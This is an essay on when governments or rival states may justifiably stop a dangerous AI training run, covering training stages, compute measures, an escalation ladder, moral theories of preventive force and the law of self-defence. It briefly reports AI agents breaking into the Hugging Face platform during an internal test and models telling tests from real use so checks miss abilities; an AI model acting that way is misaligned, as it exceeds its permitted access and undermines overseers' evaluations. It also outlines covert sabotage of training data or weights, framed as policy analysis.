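# Thresholds for intervening against dangerous AI training runs

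## What a training run is and how outsiders can stop one

A training run is the computation that creates an AI model or changes an existing one. Thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest runs cost so much that only a handful of companies attempt them, and some researchers, officials and company heads think one of these runs could produce a system capable of very large-scale harm. This raises the question of whether outsiders should ever stop a run before it has done any damage, and on what evidence. The developer's own government, an international body or a rival state might intervene, using methods that range from a written request for documents to a missile strike.

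People have long asked similar questions about when to intervene against armies massing at a border or half-built reactors. The answers depend on what an observer can see, how long the work takes, and what survives an attack. Answering these questions for AI starts with understanding the stages of a training run.

### From raw data to a released system

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, developers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful or private content. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or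 hundreds of thousands of chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers may train it further on a narrow set of examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The score can come from human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Post-training usually needs less computing power than pre-training, but the same report attributes recent gains increasingly to it, and to letting models compute for longer when in use, rather than to sheer size. Post-training can also teach a model to act as an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To learn this, the model has to run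 real commands and get real results back while it trains.

During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, because hardware fails often in a run of this size and without them a failure would mean starting again. The developer can test a checkpoint, resume training from it or move it to other machines. An outsider who cuts the power therefore destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint, and the run can continue wherever the developer has a copy and enough chips.

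Deployment comes next, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often use the most advanced systems internally first. Outside customers usually get access over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download ("open weights"). Further rounds of fine-tuning follow release, so training has no clear end date.

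The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications of the kind the chips perform. It is a total and not a speed, which people confuse all the time; even Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, gloss a proposed legal limit on total FLOP as operations "per second". The total is the number of chips, times the operations each one performs in a second, times the seconds the run lasts. Suppose 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

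10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Twice as many chips would reach the same total in half the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Drafters of treaties and laws like FLOP because it lets them set a precise threshold. But a run with a small total can still matter a great deal if it starts from a strong model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a DeepSeek model that acquired much of a stronger model's reasoning ability through fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding the original pre-training.

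### Where danger can arise

A model that learns to use tools through reinforcement learning can take actions during training, before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, together with internal use of its best models, as the highest-risk work, because both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. An agent with that access can act on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test, not in training, so a rule that covered only the adjustment of weights would have missed it.

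Internal use creates a separate risk because the model then helps build its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the tasks that count as privileged for this reason, including generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A fault in a model doing these tasks could pass into the next model or into the tests meant to catch it. Testing a model before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access.

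Outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with drug development. Drug companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols before testing starts, but most of an AI company's duties begin when it releases a system, and outsiders learn about internal systems only if the company chooses to disclose them.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) counts theft among the harms that can occur before any public launch, alongside misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems. A model's weights are a very large file, and a thief who copies them needs neither the data nor the months of pre-training. Ordering the original developer to stop would not prevent the thief from using the copy.

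After release, whether a model can be withdrawn depends on who holds the weights. When a US export-control order reached the developer Anthropic in June 2026, the company could disable two models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Nobody can recall open weights. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to come before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards a government would have to police the running of models as well as their training, which would require far more intrusive controls. This reasoning doesn't depend on their wider forecast that superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would probably be fatal. But the earlier a run is halted, the less anyone knows about what it would have produced.

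### Ways of stopping a run

The table sets out the possible interventions from the mildest to the most violent.

| Intervention | The developer's own government | A foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Can compel answers where a statute allows it | Can ask, or spy |
| Inspection | Can send officials or auditors to the site | Needs a treaty or the host's consent |
| Order to pause | Can back the order with fines | Has no authority to give one; can threaten sanctions |
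| Cutting off chips or power | Can instruct chip sellers, cloud firms and utilities | Can refuse to sell chips or rent out computing |
| Seizure | Can take machines and stored weights, given legal authority | Would need soldiers on the ground |
| Cyber sabotage | Has little need of it | Can corrupt the run in secret or disable the site openly |
| Armed strike | Has almost no conceivable use for it | Can destroy the buildings or their power supply |

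Within their own borders, governments have so far concentrated on the milder measures. In the United States, much of this action is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other partners, and that a bill introduced in November would make a review by the National Security Agency compulsory. The companies that signed a White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The European Union has gone further. In August 2026 it gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers,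 according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The power to order a halt is rarer. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but the bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not cover an unreleased model, which is what a training run produces. In September, California's governor signed an order to explore a kill switch because, he said, the president was doing nothing (AFP, *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

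Chip controls let a government affect training runs in other countries by regulating its own companies. For example, the US rules of November 2026 restrict remote access to advanced American chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says the rules aim to limit China's use of those chips for training. Such controls are more likely to slow future runs than to stop a current one, because a developer with chips already installed can keep training.

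A state that wants to stop a run under way in a rival's territory has harsher options. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes them in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. Large runs also fail by accident, so the victim may never be sure that sabotage was the cause. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The paper argues that states will be driven to threaten these actions, and that the threat, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, will deter anyone from bidding for dominance through AI.

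The lower rungs might well fail in the cases that matter most. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that large pre-training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, whereas a small amount of post-training on an existing model could give foreign governments no early warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers harden their projects against hacking, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) judges that a preventive war against a peer or near-peer would probably be extremely damaging for the United States. The target of an intervention would also respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, to the theft of American weights or attacks on American AI infrastructure, which could include another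 country's preventive sabotage.

An international body would have only the powers that states lend it. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors who have continuing physical access to large groups of chips. The coalition would respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to disrupting the project.

Acting at home and acting abroad therefore differ in more than legality. A government dealing with its own developer can demand records, question staff, and order a short pause, then lift it if the concern proves unfounded. A foreign state usually knows less and has less precise tools, and it cannot undo a strike. It may thus be considering the most force with the weakest evidence.

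### Intent, preparation and urgency

Evidence about a training run can show the developer's intent, its preparation, and the urgency of stopping it. Intent is what the developer is trying to bring about. Preparation is what it has already done towards building a dangerous system, including the chips it has installed, the data and code it has assembled, and the people it has hired. Urgency is how far waiting would raise the danger or remove the chance to stop it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used similar elements in a well-known test for when striking first is justified. The three don't always occur together. A small firm that announces it will build superintelligence but owns few chips has declared its intent and prepared almost nothing. If a cautious firm is about to publish the weights of a model it has barely tested, the case is urgent whatever its intent.

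Whoever decides whether to intervene can raise a false alarm, by acting against a run that was not dangerous, or miss a danger, by failing to stop a run that was. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a version of this trade-off for policy in general, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The right balance depends on how much harm the intervention itself does. OpenAI has an internal rule for an intervention that does little harm. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is a false positive, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping when in doubt is sensible if a mistake wastes some hours of computing,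 but it would be indefensible if the intervention were an air strike.

Better evidence would make the choice easier, but the physical signs of a run reveal little about its purpose. The same chips in the same buildings train coding assistants, models for drug discovery and models that break into networks, using much of the same code. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) states that neither a model's architecture nor its training compute legally makes it a weapon, but that developing, modifying or deploying it for military effect can. A mistaken attack would also hit bystanders. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to accept inspections partly because they worry about strikes on data centres that only run consumer services. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that hostile operations will extend to the electrical and water projects that data centres depend on.

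Knowing the developer's intentions would not fully solve the problem, because a company can honestly tell inspectors that it intends a harmless product and still train a dangerous one. New capabilities sometimes appear that no one predicted. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so the developer's own checks may miss a dangerous ability.

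## Moral arguments about intent, preparation and urgency

Most philosophical writing about stopping harm before it happens concerns war. Philosophers call a strike preemptive if it forestalls an imminent attack, and preventive if the feared attack is further off. Many accept preemption, but prevention is much harder to defend. Bombing a data centre during a training run would nearly always be preventive, because nobody is about to attack and the system that might do the harm is unfinished. The same arguments are also relevant when a government orders its own developer to pause, even though this is not war, because the order takes something from people who have not yet hurt anyone.

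### Walzer's test

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a sufficient threat can justify a first strike, even if an attack is not imminent. He considered a threat sufficient when the adversary plainly intends to do injury, it is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger, and waiting, or doing anything short of fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

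A rule of strict imminence, such as the nineteenth-century *Caroline* test, allows a state to strike first only when it has no time left to deliberate. Walzer thought this too narrow. His main example was the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel attacked Egypt after Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved its army into Sinai. Walzer judged the attack legitimate without claiming that an Egyptian assault was hours away. He argued that a country that must keep its reservists under arms for weeks, while its enemy decides whether to fight, is already losing its security. But he opposed strikes against a merely possible enemy, because the soldiers killed in them were "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

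In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the timing of an attack matters mostly as evidence of future harm. All defence is preventive in a sense, because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attack in progress is very good evidence that more harm is coming, but other evidence could in principle be as good. McMahan imagines a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed by an illness. The patient has found a detailed plan in his enemy's diary to kill him while he cannot move. The police do not believe him, and only one hospital can keep him alive. If he waits until the attack is imminent, he will be helpless. McMahan thinks he is morally permitted to kill his enemy now.

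A state that waited until a hostile AI system was about to act might be as helpless as the patient, but few governments will know as much about a foreign laboratory as the patient learns from the diary. McMahan also explains that the law forbids individuals to act as the patient does because police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. A government can act as the police towards its own developers, but no such body has authority over two rival states.

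### Knowledge, certainty and liability

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that some preventive wars are permissible, depending mostly on what the government striking first knows. The threat must be substantial, the enemy's attack must be unjust and coming eventually, and waiting must seriously raise the risk. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these things. Dipert requires evidence that is overwhelming, or "all but certain", from sources that have usually been right before. A graver threat lowers this standard, but a "somewhat likely" attack is never enough.

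Dipert denies that urgency is a separate condition. He argues that people should usually wait because time brings information and lets them correct their mistakes, so someone with perfect foreknowledge would not need the threat to be urgent. For training runs, this seems only partly right. Waiting does bring information, since the developer can test each checkpoint, but it also gives milder measures time to work, which is a reason to hold back even if one knows the run is dangerous. Dipert's argument leaves out this reason because it assumes that the peaceful options have already run out.

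In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara calls force preemptive when the threat is highly certain and preventive when it is uncertain, regardless of when the attack is expected. He compares a state that faces a 5% chance of attack in three days with one that faces a 95% chance of attack in ten years. Each must strike now or lose its ability to repel the attack. An imminence rule would allow force in the first case and forbid it in the second, which Vergara thinks is the wrong way round. He considers preventive force, as he defines it, unjustified, and gives the example of a state that invades its neighbour over a 10% chance of being invaded.

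That conclusion follows rather easily from the new definitions. Few defenders of imminence would accept a 5% threat as grounds for attack just because it was close; on McMahan's reading, imminence matters because it usually makes an attack probable. A bigger problem with applying Vergara's standard to AI is that it ignores the size of the harm, so a 5% chance of a border raid counts the same as a 5% chance of annihilation. His remarks on signals are more useful. Most people who buy knives never attack anyone, so buying a knife is weak evidence of murderous plans, while grabbing one and shouting threats is strong evidence. Buying 10,000 chips is more like buying the knife, so it is fairly weak evidence of dangerous plans.

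McMahan thinks a test based only on evidence leaves out the targets of the force, who must have done something to lose their right not to be attacked. If they have, and the force is necessary to avert the threat and proportionate to it, he calls them *liable*, meaning that the force does not wrong them and they have no grounds for complaint. Under a *lesser-evil* justification, the victim keeps that right, but others override it to prevent something much worse. They therefore wrong the victim and owe him compensation. McMahan's example is a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes whose carriers have a greater than 99% chance of becoming serial killers. Perhaps society may lock him away, but because he has committed no crime, this would be a quarantine, and society would have to go to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life.

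McMahan describes several ways to become liable in advance. A person may already have committed an offence that contributes to the later threat, like a violent husband who holds his wife captive. He may have started to carry out a plan, like the enemy with the diary. More controversially, he may only have formed an intention, since even that makes his victim's death more likely. McMahan's later essay, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, adds a man who is still deciding whether to commit murder. If his deliberating raises the risk to his victim from almost nothing to 10%, and nobody will have another chance to stop him, McMahan sees no reason why the innocent party should bear that risk. He admits that such cases don't matter in practice, because nobody can detect a bare intention.

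The people killed in war are usually soldiers who may know nothing about their leaders' plans. In his earlier essay, McMahan treats this as a strong reason against preventive war. In the later one, he argues that soldiers can be liable if they chose to join the army, would obey an order to fight an unjust war, and will receive that order. Engineers at an AI laboratory are closer to the planners than to these soldiers. They know what they are building, and a run might become dangerous without anyone making a further decision, whereas a soldier still has to choose to fight. The guards, cleaners and technicians at a data centre have a much weaker connection to the danger, but they are more likely to be in the building if it is attacked.

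### Three kinds of intent

Walzer wrote his first condition, a manifest intent to injure, with enemy states in mind, and it fits AI companies badly. A developer might intend to harm people, to build a prohibited system, or to continue training despite a known grave risk. Outsiders would need different evidence to establish each of these intentions, and each supports a different response.

Few developers seem to intend harm. Most want to sell a product, make discoveries, or finish before a competitor they trust less. A state project to train a model that can disable a neighbour's power grid could meet Walzer's first condition, a manifest intent to injure, and so could a project that aims to subdue rival states. An ordinary commercial run does not meet it, however large.

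A company that tries to impress investors by boasting that it is building superintelligence may alarm a foreign government without threatening anyone. McMahan discusses an actor whose clients hire him to scare a horror-film fan. The fan believes he is about to die and shoots the actor dead. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor made himself liable to death merely by trying to frighten someone. But he thinks people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less ground for complaint when others act on that appearance. A company that boasts might therefore have to accept an inspection that it could otherwise fairly resent.

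The intent to build a forbidden system can partly substitute for malice in justifying intervention, provided that someone with authority has forbidden it. On McMahan's account, an earlier offence can help justify preventive action only if it is of a kind that can justify defensive action and makes the offender responsible for an increased risk of attack. The husband who holds his wife captive meets both conditions, but he would not if he had only cheated on his taxes. McMahan also suggests that if Iraq had really possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, its breach of the 1991 ceasefire, together with the threat from the weapons, might have made it liable to preventive action.

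By the same reasoning, secretly assembling chips for a run banned by treaty would be the kind of offence that can help justify intervention, while filing a computing report a week late would not. The argument is weak without a treaty, because a developer who ignores a rival state's announcement that it will tolerate no superintelligence project breaks no promise. Even when a ban is valid, violating it proves only that the developer defied it. How strongly the violation suggests that the run is dangerous depends on how well the drafters chose what to ban.

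Going ahead despite a known grave risk is the most promising substitute, because it requires neither malice nor a treaty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the philosopher Michael Otsuka's conditions for being responsible for a threat: the person is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that what she is doing is dangerous. Staff who record a serious chance of disaster and then start the training run meet all three conditions.

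This does not make Walzer's test work as he framed it. An enemy who wants to injure you will look for another way if you stop him, whereas a developer who runs a risk for the sake of some other goal would be glad to reach that goal safely. Outsiders can offer the developer more time, help with testing, or an assurance that its competitors will stop too. As long as such offers might work, outsiders can hardly claim that force is the only option.

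Walzer's other conditions also need adjusting. Preparation is weaker evidence here than in war, because preparing a training run has more peaceful uses than massing an army at a border. Urgency changes from week to week within a single project. It is low before training starts, when a government loses little by asking questions, and highest just before irreversible steps such as publishing the weights or giving an agent access to outside networks.

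A foreign state may face a further deadline, because a strike will achieve little once the developer has copied the weights to a protected site. McMahan's defence of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor relies partly on a similar deadline, because bombing the reactor after it became active would have released radioactive material. His defence also relies on his understanding that the raid killed nobody. A deadline shows only that force will soon stop working, so using force still needs a separate justification.

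### Careful developers who turn out to be wrong

A developer might take every reasonable precaution, honestly believe that its run is safe, and be mistaken. Philosophers' stock example of this problem is a conscientious driver who looks after her car and drives carefully, but loses control of it through no fault of her own. The car will kill a pedestrian unless he blows it up with her inside.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. Kimberly Ferzan holds that people are liable only if they are to blame, which the driver is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that the driver is liable simply because she will otherwise violate the pedestrian's right to life. McMahan and Otsuka also consider her liable, but because she chose an activity that she knew could kill, which makes it fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to. Jonathan Quong argues that she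 is not liable, because careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right that others give it up. In his view, people become liable when they treat others as if they lacked rights that they actually have.

Bazargan (2016) takes a middle position in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*. On his Complex Account, the harm to which people are liable rises with their responsibility for a threat. He rejects the Simple Account, on which even slight responsibility for a lethal threat makes a person liable to lethal force if nothing milder will stop her. The driver is a little responsible, so she is liable to some harm but not to death, and never to more harm than is needed to stop her. If a painful pinch would stop her, she is liable only to the pinch. If only killing her will work, the pedestrian may still do it. Her liability justifies part of the harm, and the rest is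 justified as the lesser evil, because it is better to kill someone who is already liable to substantial harm than to let her kill someone who is liable to none.

Ferzan and David Rodin think it unfair to hold the driver liable when she did everything morally required of her. Bazargan replies with the example of a wounded walker who breaks a window to get bandages from an empty cabin. The walker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the window. The example shows that people who act permissibly may owe compensation afterwards, but it does not by itself show that others may use force on them beforehand. The cabin's owner could not rightly have kept the walker out. Bazargan answers that saving the walker's life really was the better outcome, so nobody had good reason to prevent it. That reasoning does not apply to a car heading for an innocent pedestrian, or to a training run that is in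 fact going to cause a disaster.

These arguments are weaker when a person could not have foreseen the harm. McMahan would not hold a man responsible if a terrorist had secretly wired his phone to a bomb, because the man had no reason to suspect that making a call could kill. AI developers cannot easily claim the same ignorance, since they know that new models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted. Their suppliers may share the responsibility. Many people think that someone who knowingly makes poisoned arrows for a killer is as liable as the killer, and a cloud company that rents chips for a training run it knows to be dangerous seems to be in a similar position.

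These views therefore disagree about the careful but mistaken developer mainly when the force is severe. A company loses time and money in a pause, which is surely below Bazargan's ceiling on the harm that may be imposed on even a slightly responsible person. Those who think the developer blameless can defend the pause as the lesser evil. A liable developer has no claim to compensation for its losses, but if the government justified the pause by overriding the developer's rights for the greater good, it owes compensation, as society does to the quarantined boy. Having to pay for false alarms also gives officials a reason to avoid them.

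To use Quong's defence of driving against even a pause, developers would have to show that frontier training as a practice, including its worst outcomes, is worth the risk for everyone it endangers. Driving meets this test more easily because drivers and pedestrians are largely the same people and the risk on any one trip is tiny. Most of the people endangered by frontier training had no say in it.

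Lethal force has to pass stricter tests. Harming people who are not liable to be harmed is permissible only if it prevents a considerably greater harm, so the presence of guards and cleaners at a data centre counts heavily against bombing it. The intervening state's earlier choices matter too. The encyclopedia describes a man who destroys his stun gun and then says he had no choice but to shoot his attacker. Jonas Haeg argues that such choices make force harder to justify when the attacker is not culpable. A state that walked out of talks on mutual inspection would be in much the same position if it later called bombing the only way to stop a well-meaning laboratory.

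The intervening state can also be the careful party who is mistaken. In another standard example, a woman who knows that a murderer is on the loose shoots his innocent twin on her doorstep, with good evidence that he is the murderer. On McMahan's view, that evidence frees her from blame but not from liability to defensive force, because the man was innocent. By the same reasoning, if a state bombed a harmless run based on excellent intelligence, the other side could claim that it was entitled to shoot back.

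### A 5% chance of catastrophe

A hypothetical laboratory hopes to cure diseases, has broken no law and takes what precautions it can. Its staff estimate a 5% chance that its next training run will lead to a catastrophe, say 100 million deaths. They start the run anyway because they believe a less careful competitor will otherwise build a similar system first. Their own government could order a pause, but a rival state that has learned of the estimate could stop the run only with missiles.

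Walzer's test rules out the missiles because the staff do not intend to injure anyone. Vergara's rules them out because a 5% chance of catastrophe is far from certain, and Dipert's because it is far from "all but certain", even with the allowance he makes for grave threats. But although the catastrophe is uncertain, the laboratory is certainly exposing millions of people to a serious risk. Vergara argues that people have a duty not to act riskily when others might get hurt, and that drunk driving is wrong even when nobody is harmed. He directs the argument at states that strike too soon, but it applies at least as well to the laboratory. His standard also works badly when such runs are repeated. It would not justify force against any single run, yet if the risks are independent, fourteen runs are more likely than not to produce a catastrophe (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

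McMahan's would-be murderer imposes a 10% risk on one person. The laboratory's staff impose a 5% risk on vastly more people, but they are not contemplating murder, so they are more like the conscientious driver. However, she would not be conscientious if each trip had a 5% chance of killing someone. The staff are far more morally responsible than she is, and even Ferzan might find them culpable unless their argument about the competitor is sound.

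But the driver's car is already heading for the pedestrian, whereas the 5% figure could describe either a real chance, like the roll of a die, or the staff's ignorance about a system that either is dangerous or is not. If it mostly reflects ignorance, the staff threaten nobody in nineteen cases out of twenty. McMahan would not hold them liable in those cases, just as he does not hold soldiers liable who would have refused to fight, and Thomson's view has the same consequence. The rival state cannot tell which case it faces, so liability is a poor basis for killing anyone here.

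The staff's reason for starting the run is also a problem for Quong's account. They believe they are choosing the lesser evil, and they do not deny that the people at risk have rights. David Clark objects that on Quong's account, a person who mistakenly holds this belief escapes liability. A laboratory could then escape liability by sincerely misjudging the race it is in, which seems a better reason to doubt Quong's account than to excuse the laboratory.

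Bazargan's approach gives the most usable answer. The staff are responsible enough to lose the run, and perhaps the use of their chips for a while. If they are sincere, it is hard to see how they could be liable to be killed, so a lethal strike would have to be justified largely as the lesser evil.

The staff's estimate is good enough evidence to justify a pause but not a strike. Expected deaths favour a strike, since 5% of 100 million is 5 million and a strike might kill 200 people. McMahan thinks that only harms close to apocalyptic could justify preventive war on this kind of calculation, and this harm is that large. But the comparison holds only if the estimate is sound, the strike ends the danger rather than moving it to another building, and the laboratory's government does not retaliate. A 5% chance that the strike starts a war that kills 100 million people would cancel the whole advantage.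 During a pause the competitor may pull ahead, but a pause kills nobody and the government that orders it can lift it.

### The pretext objection

The most common objection to preventive war is that permitting it gives aggressors an excuse, and McMahan thinks this may also be the most compelling objection. Any state can claim that its victim was going to attack one day. States that fear being attacked on this pretext then have a reason to strike first. AI could make this worse, because a state that is falling behind has the strongest motive to call the leader's training runs dangerous.

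One safeguard is for a government to apply every criterion to itself. The Bush administration justified the 2003 war by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons, record of aggression and hostile rhetoric, and critics replied that the same was true of the United States. A government that would bomb a foreign laboratory over an estimated 5% risk has to accept that others may bomb its own laboratories over the same estimate. McMahan doubts that governments would apply the criteria so evenly, since the citizens of most countries believe that any threat their own country poses is just.

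Dipert replies that a ban on preventive war has drawbacks too, because it lets an enemy prepare undisturbed. He tested the claim with computer tournaments in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players mainly copied their opponent's last move. Others also struck first when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes did so by mistake. The players who struck first often did better, and with some settings total destruction fell. But when much more than about 10% of the preventive attacks were mistaken, destruction rose for both sides.

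Dipert acknowledges that the 10% figure shifted with the payoffs he chose. Players in the program also had warning of their opponent's next move, which real governments have to guess. Even at face value, the result counts against bombing laboratories over a 5% risk of catastrophe. Of twenty such strikes, nineteen would hit runs that were not going to cause one, while Dipert's 10% ceiling allows about two mistaken strikes.

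Dipert also suggests that a government probably does not know enough to act if it cannot persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services. This check would stop some pretexts, but it can also pass a mistaken case. He thought that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably satisfied it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, yet Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

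His advice on secrecy makes the problem worse. He warns states against announcing exactly what would trigger a strike, because an enemy would arm right up to the line or hide whatever lay beyond it. AI developers could similarly train just below a published computing limit. But nobody can check whether a state has kept to conditions it never published. This objection has less force against a pause under domestic law. A government could still abuse that power, for instance to favour a company it likes, but the developer could sue while it still had its model weights and staff.

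## The law of self-defence and past strikes on suspected weapons programmes

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against one another, with only three exceptions. The state where the force takes place can consent to it, and the Security Council can authorise it to meet a threat to the peace. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". The state must report its actions to the Council immediately. The Council is unlikely to help against the largest training runs, because most of them are in the United States and China, and each has a veto. A state that wants to use force against a run abroad will therefore have to claim self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how early that right begins.

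### From strict imminence to the last window

The classic statement of the right of self-defence comes from a dispute over a ship. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In letters of 1841 and 1842, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and show that its forces had done no more than that need required. The Nuremberg and Tokyo war-crimes tribunals later cited the formula.

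Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, describes the range of current views. Some lawyers, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, have read Article 51's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so that a victim must wait for the attack. They worry, among other things, that a vaguer rule would lead states to preempt each other's preemptive strikes. Deeks thinks only a minority still holds this view. Many states and scholars accept force against an imminent attack because they think the "inherent" right in Article 51 is the one Webster described. On this view, the state must be virtually certain that the attack is coming, and know when, where and from whom.

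Others find the *Caroline* formula too strict. The political scientist Michael Doyle points out that almost no use of force in history has satisfied it. These critics would let a state act in the "last window of opportunity" to defend itself effectively, if the enemy has the intent and the capacity to attack. Walzer's conditions are similar. For example, a state could bomb a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not if it merely worried that the owner might do so one day.

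Preventive force goes further, because the state does not know when or where the attack will come. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 claimed a right to use force despite such uncertainty, but few governments or lawyers accept that claim. A UN panel on security threats answered in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive action should present it to the Security Council.

Deeks quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman, who defends strict imminence on the grounds that waiting gives other measures time to work and tends to expose the enemy's real intentions. Strict imminence is therefore partly a way to get better evidence before using force. The rule works well against armies, because they have to move before they attack, but an AI developer can finish a dangerous training run without doing anything that reveals what it will do with the model.

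### Necessity in place of imminence

Some recent writers want to replace imminence with necessity. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, argues that his colleagues have misread Webster. He would allow force if the adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, if alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and if competent intelligence indicates that the state must act now. The attack can be some way off if the adversary is approaching "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking it would bring prohibitive losses. Oakley also thinks that building a weapon that could threaten another state's existence begins to satisfy the armed-attack condition, if the builder intends to use it and is able to. A government that strikes on these grounds owes the public a full account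 of its evidence.

Oakley is right that an imminent attack can be trivial and that the chance to prevent a grave one can disappear early. His reading of Webster is harder to accept, because a need that leaves "no moment for deliberation" is plainly urgent. Strategic immunity would also be dangerous to apply to AI. Any country whose lead in AI makes it hard to attack is approaching strategic immunity, even if it plans no aggression, so a rival could treat the lead itself as a reason to strike. Only the requirement of intent prevents this, and intelligence agencies usually know less about a country's intent than about its equipment.

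*Updating the Caroline Doctrine* (Jonas and Breeden, 2024) argues that since the 1980s a new rule has been developing that permits force to prevent hostile states from building nuclear weapons. The argument rests partly on the treaties in which states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. The paper also lists earlier proposals. Leah Schloss would ask whether a threatening nuclear programme, rather than an attack, is imminent. Rachel Weise would allow a strike only against activity that is already illegal, and only by a state that is specifically threatened, has kept its own non-proliferation promises and has first taken the matter to the UN.

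No treaty in force bans training runs above a certain size, so a rule that depends on broken promises does not yet help anyone who wants to stop one. Weise's condition about the attacker's own conduct would also be hard for a government to meet if it was racing to build the same kind of system.

### Whether a training run can be an armed attack

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, and that the United States therefore could not respond with force in self-defence.

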